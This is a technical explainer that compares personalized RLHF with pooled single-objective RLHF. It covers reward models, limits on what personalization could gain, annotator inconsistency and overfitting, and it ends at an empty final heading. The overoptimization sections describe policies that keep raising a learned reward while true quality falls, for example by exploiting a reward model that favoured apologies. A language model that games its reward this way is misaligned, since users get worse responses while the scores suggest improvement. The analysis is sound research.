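# Comparing personalized alignment with single-objective RLHF: baselines, reward-model overfitting and held-out preference tests

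## What personalized and single-objective alignment each optimize

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to fit a language model to what people want. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those choices, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The ordinary version, single-objective RLHF, pools everyone's choices and uses one set of scores for all users. Personalized alignment makes the answers depend on who is asking, so someone who likes two-line replies and someone who likes a page of explanation would get different answers to the same question. Papers that propose a personalized method usually report that it beats single-objective RLHF. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know what each method was trained to do and what the researchers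 measured.

### Preference pairs and the learned reward

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which one a person chose. A reward model maps a prompt x and a response y to a number, r(x, y). To connect the numbers with the choices, most of this work uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

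P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a one-half probability of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% probability, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% probability. Training fits the reward function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. This formula depends only on the difference between rewards, so rewards of 100 and 50 fit a choice exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0, as Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. A reward therefore doesn't measure an amount of satisfaction, and comparing one user's learned reward with another's requires first putting both on a common scale.

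The language model that writes the responses is the policy, π. It starts as a copy of a model that has already learned from written demonstrations (the supervised fine-tuned, or SFT, model), and training then maximizes

average r(x, y) over the policy's own responses − β · KL(π, π_SFT)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that distance. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, applied this penalty at every token to limit overoptimization, in which a policy scores higher on the learned reward model while its true quality falls.

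This objective has an exact solution, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, write as

π(y given x) = π_SFT(y given x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. The same equation also runs backwards: any policy implies a reward, β · log(π / π_SFT) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone and cancels when two responses to that prompt are compared. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) (DPO) uses this to fit the policy straight to the preference pairs, with no separate reward model. The KL constraint is still there, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, because the starting model appears inside the loss. DPO on pooled pairs therefore counts as single-objective RLHF too.

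### What one reward learns from users who disagree

Suppose two users judge the same pairs of responses, and one always picks the detailed answer while the other always picks the concise one. The pooled data then contain each pair twice, with opposite preferences. A single reward function fits these data best by scoring both responses equally and predicting a 50% chance of either choice, which helps neither user. Poddar and colleagues use this case to motivate their method.

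Uneven splits are worse for the smaller side. Li and colleagues prove that when several users judge the same pair, a sufficiently flexible pooled reward predicts exactly the share of them who chose each response. If seven of ten users want the long answer, the fitted difference in reward is ln(0.7 / 0.3), about 0.85, so the model ranks the long answer first for everybody. Its accuracy is 70% overall, but it is always wrong about the other three users. Training the policy then widens the gap because, by the formula above, it multiplies the odds of the long answer against the short one by exp(0.85 / β), which is about 2.3 when β is 1 and about 4,800 when β is 0.1. Some pipelines also take a majority vote before training, as *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes, so the seven-to-three split enters the data as if everyone had agreed.

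In a similar experiment, Li and colleagues took the ten busiest annotators in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with paired summaries, and overwrote their choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. Ordinary DPO on the pooled pairs produced longer summaries than the starting model. The personalized version produced long summaries for the seven and empty responses for the other three. Li and colleagues count this as a success, because if shorter is always better, the ideal length is zero. Few real readers who favour short summaries would agree, so a model can satisfy a user's recorded choices perfectly and still be useless to that user.

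Vote shares fully describe the pooled reward only when each prompt has just two responses. With three or more, one number per response cannot always reproduce every share. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that the reward then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others, averaged over voters. Suppose three of five users rank A over B over C, and the other two rank B over C over A. A beats each rival by three votes to two, but B has seven pairwise wins to A's six, so the reward ranks B first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure, in which an option loses despite beating every other head-to-head, among the known defects that RLHF inherits from Borda voting. The pooled reward also fails to capture how strongly users feel. In an example from *Distributional Preference Learning*, a minority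 of low-income students care a great deal about hearing of Pell Grants, a form of US student aid, and the pooled reward gives their preference too little weight.

The pooled reward is still useful, because people want many of the same things and, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, it is the best guess available for a user who has supplied no information. Poddar and colleagues built a small dataset, Pets, with two simulated users who agree on the best and worst of four kinds of animal and disagree about the middle two. A pooled reward model built on GPT-2 predicted preferences correctly on 94.92% of all test pairs, but on only 63.27% of the disputed pairs.

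### How a user enters the system

Personalized alignment replaces the reward r(x, y) with r(x, y, u), where u is the user. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as one policy per user, each maximizing the average of r(x, y, u) over its own responses. In practice, these policies often share parameters. The most literal approach trains a separate reward model on each user's preference pairs, but each model then has little data. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice between pooled and separate rewards as a trade-off between bias and variance, because a pooled reward is systematically wrong for users with unusual tastes, while a reward fitted to one person's few pairs is noisy. Most methods compromise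 by sharing data among users whose tastes partly overlap.

One family of methods represents each user with a learned code. P-RLHF (Li et al.) prepends a user embedding, a block of trained vectors, to the prompt. In one version, the embedding is the sum of a shared part and a personal offset, e(u) = e(0) + o(u), and the training loss combines a term computed with the user's own embedding and a term computed with the shared part, which also serves as the embedding for new users. Variational Preference Learning (VPL; Poddar et al.) instead uses an encoder to infer the code from a handful of the user's past choices. The encoder outputs a probability distribution over a latent variable z, and the reward becomes r(x, y, z).

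Another family writes every user's reward as a weighted sum of components that all users share:

r(x, y, u) = w₁(u) · φ₁(x, y) + … + wₖ(u) · φₖ(x, y)

Here the components φ are learned from all users' data, and only the weights w are specific to each user. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. For a new user, they freeze the components and fit only the weights. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) propose PReF, which leaves the weights free but penalizes large ones. PReF chooses each question for a new user so that the answer is as informative as possible, and they report that 10 to 20 answers are enough. With a single component, LoRe's formula reduces to the pooled reward, which makes the two unusually easy to compare on equal terms.

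Multi-objective methods use the same sum, with components that developers name in advance, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and weights that someone chooses. If every user gets the same weights, the method is still single-objective RLHF with a composite reward. The method is personalized only when the weights differ between users, and a naive implementation then has to train a new policy for each set of weights.

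Merging avoids that problem. Developers train one policy per objective and, when a user arrives, average the parameters using the user's weights, θ(u) = w₁(u) · θ₁ + … + wₖ(u) · θₖ. Personalized Soups works this way. Such methods still need the objectives fixed in advance and the user's weights specified, as Shenfeld and colleagues point out.

The option that needs the least compute is to put the user's past choices into the prompt without training the model, so that the policy becomes π(y given x and past choices). Dong and colleagues tested a version that retrieves the three past prompts most similar to the new one and adds them with their chosen and rejected responses. A short description of the user's tastes can replace these examples. Some newer work trains the model without labelled pairs. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains on ordinary conversations, using the user's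 long-term history and their reaction to each turn.

Several of these methods produce a reward but don't generate text. To get responses, developers can train a policy on the reward, add the reward to the score of each candidate token while a fixed policy generates (reward-guided decoding), or draw N responses and keep the one with the highest reward (best-of-N). The same reward can give better or worse responses depending on which approach they use.

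### What papers measure as an alignment gain

The most common measure is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs in which the reward model scores the user's chosen response above the rejected one. Bose and colleagues report it separately for users whose earlier choices were in the training data and for new users known only from a few examples. The measure requires no new answers from users, but it tests only the reward model, not the text the policy generates.

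A second option is to test whether the policy itself ranks the pairs correctly. A policy trained with DPO ranks a pair correctly if β · log(π / π_SFT) is higher for the chosen response, and Li and colleagues report this figure among their results. For reward-guided decoding, the test uses the score that combines policy and reward during generation. This is closer to what the system does, but the test still ranks old responses written by other models.

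Users receive newly generated text, which is hard to evaluate because, as Bose and colleagues observe, the people in an existing dataset are not available to judge responses written years later. Researchers must recruit people or have a language model stand in for the user. Shenfeld and colleagues used both methods. They showed 28 volunteers 30 prompts each, learned each person's weights from the first 15 choices and used the remaining 15 as the test. Volunteers preferred the personalized responses to GPT-4o's default ones in 67% of the test comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

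A win rate like this depends heavily on the opponent. Li and colleagues trained P-RLHF on six simulated users and had GPT-4 judge the responses by each user's known preference. The personalized model won 90.94% of the time on average against a model trained with ordinary DPO, but 70.24% against the unmodified starting model with the user's preference written into the prompt. The second result is still a clear win, and impressive because the personalized model never saw the written preference, but much of the first margin came from the opponent having no information about the user. In the volunteer study, the personalized responses were revisions of GPT-4o's own, and no volunteer saw a revision steered by a pooled reward, so the 67% combines the effect of knowing the person with any effect of the revision itself.

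Held-out accuracy is no more reliable. PersonalLLM is a dataset of simulated users, each of whom scores responses by a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models. Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on it, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) later retested LoRe alongside its own method, VRF. The table gives overall held-out accuracy in percent for the most diverse set of users. PAL represents each user as a point in space and scores responses by their distance from that point.

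| Method | Bose and colleagues | *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 77.3 | 58.8 |
| Pooled reward model | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| VPL | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| PAL | 85.7 | 89.0 |
| PReF | not tested | 87.7 |
| LoRe | 93.8 | 89.0 |
| VRF | not tested | 95.3 |

LoRe leads the pooled model by 7.4 points in the earlier paper and trails it by 1.4 in the later one. In the later paper, the pooled model, which has no information about the user, beats every personalized method except the new one. The two set-ups differ, since the accuracies of their untrained reward models are almost 20 points apart, but we can't tell from the accuracies alone whether the earlier paper undertrained its pooled model or the later one undertrained LoRe. The simulated users' preferences also come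 from a weighted mixture of reward models, which is the form LoRe assumes, and real people's preferences may not follow it.

A fair comparison would vary only the information about the user, to measure what that information adds. Both methods would have the same starting model, preference pairs, tuning effort and way of using the reward to produce text.

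## Estimating how much personalization could gain on a dataset

Knowing who the user is can only help on pairs where users disagree. If everybody prefers the same response, a pooled reward model can learn that preference as well as a personalized one can. Users also need to be consistent, because someone who would choose differently tomorrow is hard to predict today, even with a lot of information about them. So the first step, before comparing methods, is to measure how often users disagree with one another and how often each user would repeat their own choice. Together, these two rates limit how much a model can gain from information about the user. If a paper reports a gain above that limit, at least part of it came from a pooled baseline that performed worse than it could have.

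### The two limits

A pooled reward model can do no better than side with the majority on every pair, so its accuracy on a pair is at most the majority's share of the users, like the 70% in the earlier seven-to-three example. Over a whole dataset,

pooled limit = average over pairs of max(p, 1 − p)

where p is the share of users who prefer the first response. Take five users who all judge the same 100 pairs, agreeing unanimously on 60 and splitting three to two on the other 40. The pooled limit is 0.60 · 1 + 0.40 · 0.60 = 0.84. A predictor that knew every user's taste perfectly would score 100%, so the room for personalization is 16 points.

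This calculation takes every recorded choice at face value, but people skim, misclick and change their minds. Suppose each label has a 10% chance of being the opposite of what the user really prefers, independently of the others. Even a perfect personal predictor now matches only 90% of the labels, because it can't foresee the slips. The pooled predictor is right about the user's real preference 84% of the time, and the label confirms it in 90% of those cases. It also gets undeserved credit when it is wrong about the preference and the label is wrong too:

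0.84 · 0.90 + 0.16 · 0.10 = 0.772

At a 10% flip rate, the limits are 77.2% and 90%, a gap of 12.8 points. In general, a flip rate of ε multiplies the noise-free gap by 1 − 2ε. At 20%, the limits are 70.4% and 80%, and the gap is 9.6 points. At 50%, the labels are random and the gap is zero.

The room is an upper limit on what personalization could gain. To gain any of it, a method has to predict from a user's earlier choices which side that user will take on a new pair. If the same two users dissent on all 40 disputed pairs because both dislike long answers, a few examples might be enough. If the dissenters change from pair to pair for no visible reason, the room is still 16 points, but perhaps no method can gain any of it.

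### Counting votes from a small panel

Averaging the majority share over the recorded votes overestimates the pooled limit when each pair has few raters, because the winning side is chosen after the votes, including any slips, are known. In the noisy example above, this would give 79.5% on average, when the true limit is 77.2%. The error can be much larger. If three people vote by tossing coins, at least two of them always agree, and the average majority share is 75%, although no predictor could beat 50%.

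Noise also inflates the share of disputed pairs. If five users agree completely but each mislabels 10% of the time, their labels are unanimous on only 59% of pairs. In the example, about 64 of the 100 pairs would therefore look disputed instead of 40.

One remedy is to find the majority among the other raters and score it against the one left out. This errs in the opposite direction. On a three-to-two split, removing a rater leaves either a tie or a majority that disagrees with that rater, so the accuracy is 30% where the true figure is 60%. Reporting both estimates at least brackets the limit. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses the same problem for emotion labels, where the estimated ceiling depends substantially on the estimator. Its rule is to claim that a classifier reaches some percentage of the ceiling only if this holds under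 the most conservative estimate, and otherwise to give a range.

### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues proposed room for personalization as a way to describe a dataset, then checked whether it predicts the gains from personalization. Their definition differs slightly from the one above because they use the accuracy of a trained pooled model as the lower bound, not the best accuracy a pooled model could reach. This is easy to calculate, but it counts every weakness of the pooled model as something personalization could fix.

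The paper used three datasets. P-SOUPS has six synthetic users with deliberately opposed tastes. TL;DR has real annotators, and the paper used the five most active. Personal-LLM, a version of the PersonalLLM data, uses eight existing reward models as simulated users. The first four rows of the table are the paper's figures, and the last two are calculated from them, assuming every user judged every pair.

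| | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | Personal-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Disputed pairs | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Pairs with at least 30% of users dissenting | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| Each user's agreement with the majority | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |
| Pooled limit | 51–59% | about 85% | 74–85% |
| Room if users never slip, in points | 41–49 | about 15 | 15–26 |

The TL;DR calculation is nearly the same as the worked example. With five users, dissent of at least 30% means a three-to-two split. That happens on 27% of pairs, while 22% split four to one and 51% are unanimous, so the average majority share is 84.8%. The share of disputed pairs is a poor guide by itself to how much personalization could gain. In Personal-LLM, users dispute 87% of the pairs, but on most of those only one or two of the eight users dissent, so a pooled model loses little. The share also tends to rise with the number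 of users, since one dissenter is enough to make a pair disputed.

Two of the eight methods, an existing reward model with no further training and the pooled model, use no information about the user. Of the other six, retrieval prompting, individual reward models and VPL work as described earlier. The conditional model is a pooled model with the user's ID written into the prompt. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) trains a small separate network to predict a user's preferences from a few examples. The jointly trained personalized model is the reward-model form of P-RLHF. The next table gives held-out accuracy in percent with the largest training set for each dataset (50,000, 35,000 and 100,000 samples).

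| Method | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | Personal-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 51 | 65 | 62 |
| Pooled reward model | 49 | 64 | 74 |
| Retrieval prompting | 48 | 49 | 51 |
| Conditional model | 50 | 61 | 72 |
| VPL | 62 | 64 | 74 |
| GPO | 51 | 59 | 81 |
| Individual reward models | 80 | 62 | 86 |
| Jointly trained personalized model | 86 | 68 | 88 |

The gains are broadly larger where personalization has more room to help. The jointly trained model beats the pooled one by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on Personal-LLM and 4 on TL;DR. Three datasets can't establish a general rule, and the two with large gains are both synthetic. Still, the calculation would have given reason not to expect a 20-point gain on TL;DR. Measuring the room from a trained pooled model would overstate it there. That model scored 64%, about 21 points below what siding with the majority would give, and disagreement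 between users can't account for any of that shortfall.

Individual reward models are a strong baseline where users differ a lot. On P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM they come second, and joint training adds 6 and 2 points respectively. On TL;DR joint training also adds 6 points, but there the individual models are worse than both the pooled model and the existing reward model, which was not trained on the data.

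With less data, the joint model is not always best, although Dong and colleagues write that it consistently is. On P-SOUPS, it scores 55% with 1,000 samples, against 74% for the individual models, but by 10,000 samples it leads, 83% to 79%. One would expect the reverse, because sharing data ought to help most when data are scarce. A plausible reason is that when users hold opposite tastes, the joint model has to learn to tell them apart before one user's data can help it predict another's preferences.

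Retrieval prompting is near chance everywhere. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the language model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the result shouldn't count as evidence against putting examples in the prompts of stronger models.

For new users on Personal-LLM, GPO did best, reaching 83% with 30 preference pairs per user and 85% with 100 pairs. The 85% score matched that of individual models trained on the full data. The pooled model scored 74%. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 73 to 75%, and fine-tuning the pooled model on the new user's few pairs made it slightly worse.

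### Minority users

The same average gain can be concentrated in a few users or spread across all of them. In the worked example, if the same two users dissent on all 40 disputed pairs, the pooled predictor scores 60% for those two and 100% for the other three. If all five users dissent equally often, it scores 84% for each of them. Personalization could add up to 16 points on average in both cases, but in the first case all of the gain would go to the two dissenters.

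Dong and colleagues define a minority user as one who agrees with the majority on less than half of the pairs. User 8 in Personal-LLM agrees with the majority on 33%, and the pooled reward model is 35% accurate for that user. Reversing all of the model's answers would raise that to 65%, and individual training raises it to 71%. The jointly trained model reaches only 57% for user 8, although it beats individual training for six of the other seven users. Joint training apparently pulled its predictions for user 8 towards the other users' preferences. Because user 8 is one of eight users, the 14-point loss relative to individual training lowers the average by less than 2 points.

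Personalization can hurt users on the majority side too. Individual models score 2 points below the pooled model for user 2 and 5 points below it for user 3, presumably because these users lost the benefit of other people's data and had few unusual preferences for an individual model to capture. GPO reaches 81% for user 8 but falls below 50% for users 2 and 7. VPL's figures match the pooled model's to the second decimal for all eight users. Either VPL learned nothing about the users here or the row is a copying error, and we can learn little about VPL from these figures in either case.

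### How consistent real users are

The simulated users in P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM never contradict themselves, so these datasets can't show how inconsistent judgments affect the possible gain from personalization. For TL;DR, the one dataset with real people, Dong and colleagues had no repeated judgments and entered a question mark for consistency. They suggest that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9, by analogy with Cronbach's alpha, for which survey researchers aim for 0.7 to 0.9. But alpha measures how consistent a person's answers to related questions are, and it doesn't convert into how often someone makes the same choice when asked again.

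*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small, direct measurement of how consistently people judge the same pair of responses. Participants compared two answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

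A repeat rate of 68% does not mean that no predictor can exceed 68%. Two judgments can disagree because either one slipped, whereas a prediction has to match only one of them. If slips are independent,

repeat rate = (1 − ε)² + ε²

and a repeat rate of 68% corresponds to a flip rate of 20%, so a perfect predictor would match 80% of the labels. The 10% flip rate in the worked example corresponds to a repeat rate of 82%. The distinction matters when judging published results. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicts 72.8% of the "much better" choices, which looks like the ceiling next to a repeat rate of 73.9%. By the formula, the ceiling for those choices is nearer 85%.

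These estimates are uncertain. Given sampling error alone, the overall repeat rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and the perfect predictor's limit from 69% to 88%. Participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer, a milder change than a reversal, presumably counted as a failure to repeat. If all five annotators judged every TL;DR pair, the flip rate there can't be a uniform 20%, because even annotators with identical tastes would then have been unanimous on only a third of the pairs, and they were unanimous on about half. Flips probably occur mostly on pairs where the annotator has little preference. Some of TL;DR's three-to-two splits may reflect guessing rather than different tastes, and a single round of votes isn't enough to tell which.

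Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) add to this doubt in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They compared ratings that the same annotator had given to nearly identical material, and counted a difference of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, 136 of 683 such pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 were. One PRISM annotator gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These differences in ratings don't show how often annotators would reverse their choice between two responses, since a response can lose 15 points and still rank first. The paper's main point, which doesn't depend on that rate, is that if somebody has no real opinion about a greeting, a model has no preference to personalize to.

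Ghafouri and colleagues partly accept the reply that a person who picks one response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which a model can usefully learn. The accuracy limit for that person on that pair is then 75%. Inconsistency that has a direction is harder to deal with. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so their errors don't cancel out as random flips would. A personalized reward model could also learn that a user reacts to surface wording or favours whichever response comes first, and this would appear as a gain in held-out accuracy.

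Good repeat tests therefore change how the pair is presented. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators saw repeated pairs after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating on a five-point scale in 16 of 24 cases, though they were rating how similar the responses were, not which they preferred. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes collecting second labels from the same annotators as a routine check, which leaves out differences of taste because it compares people with themselves.

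Two other kinds of published figure can be mistaken for measures of how consistently each person chooses. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports split-half reliabilities of about 0.97 for preferences about advertising in responses, so two random halves of the data give nearly the same averages. That can happen even when individuals are quite inconsistent, and *LLMAdBench* warns against reading the figure as a human ceiling. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a language model given the rubric behind each user's preferences picks the right response 98 to 99% of the time, compared with 75.94% for the best reward model. This shows that the labels follow the rubrics closely, but not that the users would make the same choices twice.

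### Datasets in which several people judge the same pairs

Even the first half of the calculation can't be done on many preference datasets, because each annotator judges different material. PRISM, for example, has one annotator per prompt. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two raters per response, and used MultiPref and HelpSteer2 for human judgments and PersonalLLM for synthetic ones.

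With only two or three raters per pair, how often two raters agree is a safer starting point than the majority share. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) has 3,516 human annotations of 1,350 response pairs about how AI agents handle private information, and two annotators agree on the preferred response 78.1% of the time. A model that always predicts the majority's choice must match an annotator at least as often as another random annotator does, so the pooled limit is at least 78%. It is at most about 88%, which it would reach if every pair split annotators in the same proportion. If these annotators choose by mistake 10% of the time, a personalized model could match at most 90% of their choices, so personalization could gain at most between 2 and 12 points.

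*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected three judgments on each of 1,400 conversations from trained annotators, who could also choose "neutral". The majority label matched the individual annotator's own label 79.8% of the time for harmlessness and 76.7% for helpfulness. These figures overstate the pooled limit because each annotator's own vote helped to form the majority, and items where all three differed were left out. Three people answering at random would score 71% on the same measure. Predictors did far worse than the majority label. A language model shown examples of the annotator's earlier judgments scored 49.0% for harmlessness and 52.7% for helpfulness, close to the 50.2% and 46.4% from always guessing the annotator's most common label.

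The largest dataset is Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries, and at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM.

Their work also shows that the possible gain from personalization depends on the responses as well as the users, because people can only disagree about the options they are given. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses from a language model normally, on average 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that put economic and physical security first. Asking one model to write four responses representing diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Community Alignment uses responses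 generated with this second method. A dataset of near-identical responses may therefore show little room for personalization even if its users differ sharply, while a deliberately varied one may show more than there would be in a product whose responses are all alike.

Having ten raters per prompt still doesn't show how often one person would repeat a choice. Estimating a repeat rate near 68% to within 5 points takes about 330 repeated judgments, and more if they come from only a few people. These would add little to a collection of 233,000 judgments, and without them it is impossible to tell how much of the measured disagreement comes from differences in taste.

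## Reward-model overfitting and how it distorts a comparison

Every preference dataset contains misclicks, guesses and choices that the same person wouldn't repeat. A reward model with enough parameters can overfit by learning these along with people's tastes, so that it predicts its training pairs much better than new ones. Overoptimization is a separate, later failure in which a policy keeps raising its score from an imperfect reward model after its responses have stopped getting better. This can happen even when the reward model hasn't overfitted. Held-out pairs reveal overfitting directly, but they are a poor guide to overoptimization because it appears in text that the policy writes afterwards.

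### Learning the mistakes

During training, a reward model can always lower its loss a little by widening the gap between the two rewards on a pair it already ranks correctly. The training loss can therefore keep falling long after the model has learned everything from the pairs that generalizes.

Suppose 20% of labels are wrong at random, and two reward models both identify the truly better response in every new pair. The first correctly gives that response an 80% chance of being the recorded choice, and its loss on new pairs is 0.50. The second has memorized its training pairs, including the wrong labels, and is 99% confident in every prediction. Its training loss is 0.01, but its loss on new pairs is 0.8 · 0.01 + 0.2 · 4.61 = 0.93, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by always predicting 50%. Both models still have a held-out accuracy of 80%, so they would look equal in a paper that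 reports only accuracy. The difference matters once a policy trains on the reward, because 99% confidence means a reward gap of 4.6, while 80% confidence means a gap of 1.4.

Many developers therefore stop after one pass over the data (one epoch), as OpenAI did for InstructGPT's reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that several epochs quickly overfitted the model and visibly worsened its validation loss, while changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model of that name, describes a "catastrophic collapse" when the company trained its reward model for a second epoch on the same data. Cohere instead trained in two stages, reserving about 350,000 high-quality samples for the second.

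Other teams saw less harm from extra epochs. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of response length in RLHF, used checkpoints from one or two epochs but notes that evaluation accuracy hadn't dropped much after five. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared four epochs with one on the same comparisons and found no change in the true quality of the responses that the reward model selected. Training for one epoch on four times as many comparisons helped substantially. The results may differ partly because OpenAI measured loss and *A Long Way to Go* measured accuracy, which doesn't change in the example above. One epoch is a reasonable default, but a plot of training and held-out loss is better evidence of overfitting than the number of epochs.

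A personalized model must learn some of its parameters from one person's preference pairs, often only a few dozen. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size they tried, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, barely improved on chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. That threshold isn't universal, since individual models did well on P-SOUPS with only 1,000 samples. But the preferences in P-SOUPS are stark, which presumably makes them easier to learn.

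The risk depends on how many parameters the model fits to those few pairs. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of k components and a user judged 30 pairs by tossing a coin. If k is 30 or more, some set of weights will normally reproduce all 30 answers, so the model has perfect training accuracy for a user with no preferences. For smaller k, Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem gives the probability of a perfect fit, which is one-half with 15 components and about 1 in 19,000 with 5.

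The risk of overfitting is a good reason to keep the personal part of the model small. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes LoRe's shared components as a d × k matrix, where d is the length of the vector that represents a response and k is the number of components. If d is 4,096 and k is 5, the shared part has 20,480 numbers and each new user adds five. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) also recommends having far more shared parameters than personal ones, because a new user supplies so few examples. A user embedding with thousands of free numbers needs another safeguard against overfitting, such as a penalty or very few training steps.

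### When pooling beats separate models

Separate reward models avoid the pooled model's bias but are noisier, and a simplified calculation shows where the balance tips.

Let each user's reward be a weighted sum of k features. Suppose the responses in a pair differ by about one unit on each feature, independently, and most choices are close to even. The usual theory for this kind of model (logistic regression) gives weights fitted to n pairs a total squared error of roughly 4k/n. Using the average user's weights instead gives an error of D, the squared distance between this user's weights and the average. Separate fitting is therefore better when

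n > 4k / D

With ten features and a user who differs from the average by one unit on a single feature, D is 1 and the break-even point is 40 pairs. If the difference is half a unit, the break-even point rises to 160 pairs. Dong and colleagues' results fit this pattern, with individual models performing much better than the pooled one on P-SOUPS and slightly worse on TL;DR.

Another estimate comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI experiment with RLHF, in which doubling the training data raised the reward model's validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. If eight users contribute equally, pooling gives each of them eight times as much data, or three doublings, which would add about 3.3 points at that rate. A separate model would help a user only if disagreement with the other seven lowered the pooled model's accuracy for that user by more than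 this. However, OpenAI's dataset was much larger than one person's, and doubling the data presumably raises accuracy more for someone who starts with 20 pairs.

As an intermediate option, Park and colleagues propose grouping users into clusters, with one reward model per cluster. Adding clusters reduces bias but increases variance. A penalty that pulls each user's weights towards the average has a similar effect, and its influence shrinks as that user supplies more preference pairs.

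The ranking of two methods can reverse when the number of pairs per user changes, as it did for joint and individual training on P-SOUPS. A comparison at a single data size can't show where the ranking reverses.

### How a policy over-optimizes

To measure overoptimization, researchers need to know the true quality of a great many responses, which is expensive if people have to judge them. Gao and colleagues avoided this by letting InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model play the part of the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimized policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model. The paper appeared in 2022 and at a conference in 2023, and later work on the subject still starts from its two formulas. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting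 policy, the gold reward R followed

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

R is measured relative to the starting policy. The constants a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data, and differ between the two methods. Both curves rise and then fall, with the best-of-N curve peaking at d = a/(2b) and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then successfully predicted the results up to N = 60,000. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

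For best-of-N, the KL divergence can be calculated directly as log N − (N − 1)/N. Its square root, d, is about 1.35 when choosing from 16 responses and only 3.2 when choosing from 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence to get the same improvement, so the same d doesn't mean the same amount of optimization in both methods.

Noise in the learned reward explains part of the shortfall. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both have normal distributions, then selecting responses with high learned rewards also selects lucky errors. On average, true reward rises by only

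Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

of the rise in learned reward. When the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is illusory. A reward fitted to one user's 30 pairs is usually noisier than a pooled one, so overfitting makes this loss worse for personalized methods.

But noise of this kind can't make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training pairs. For example, longer answers may be better within the usual range, and the policy then produces answers longer than any in those pairs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of this problem, in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

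### What later work confirmed and changed

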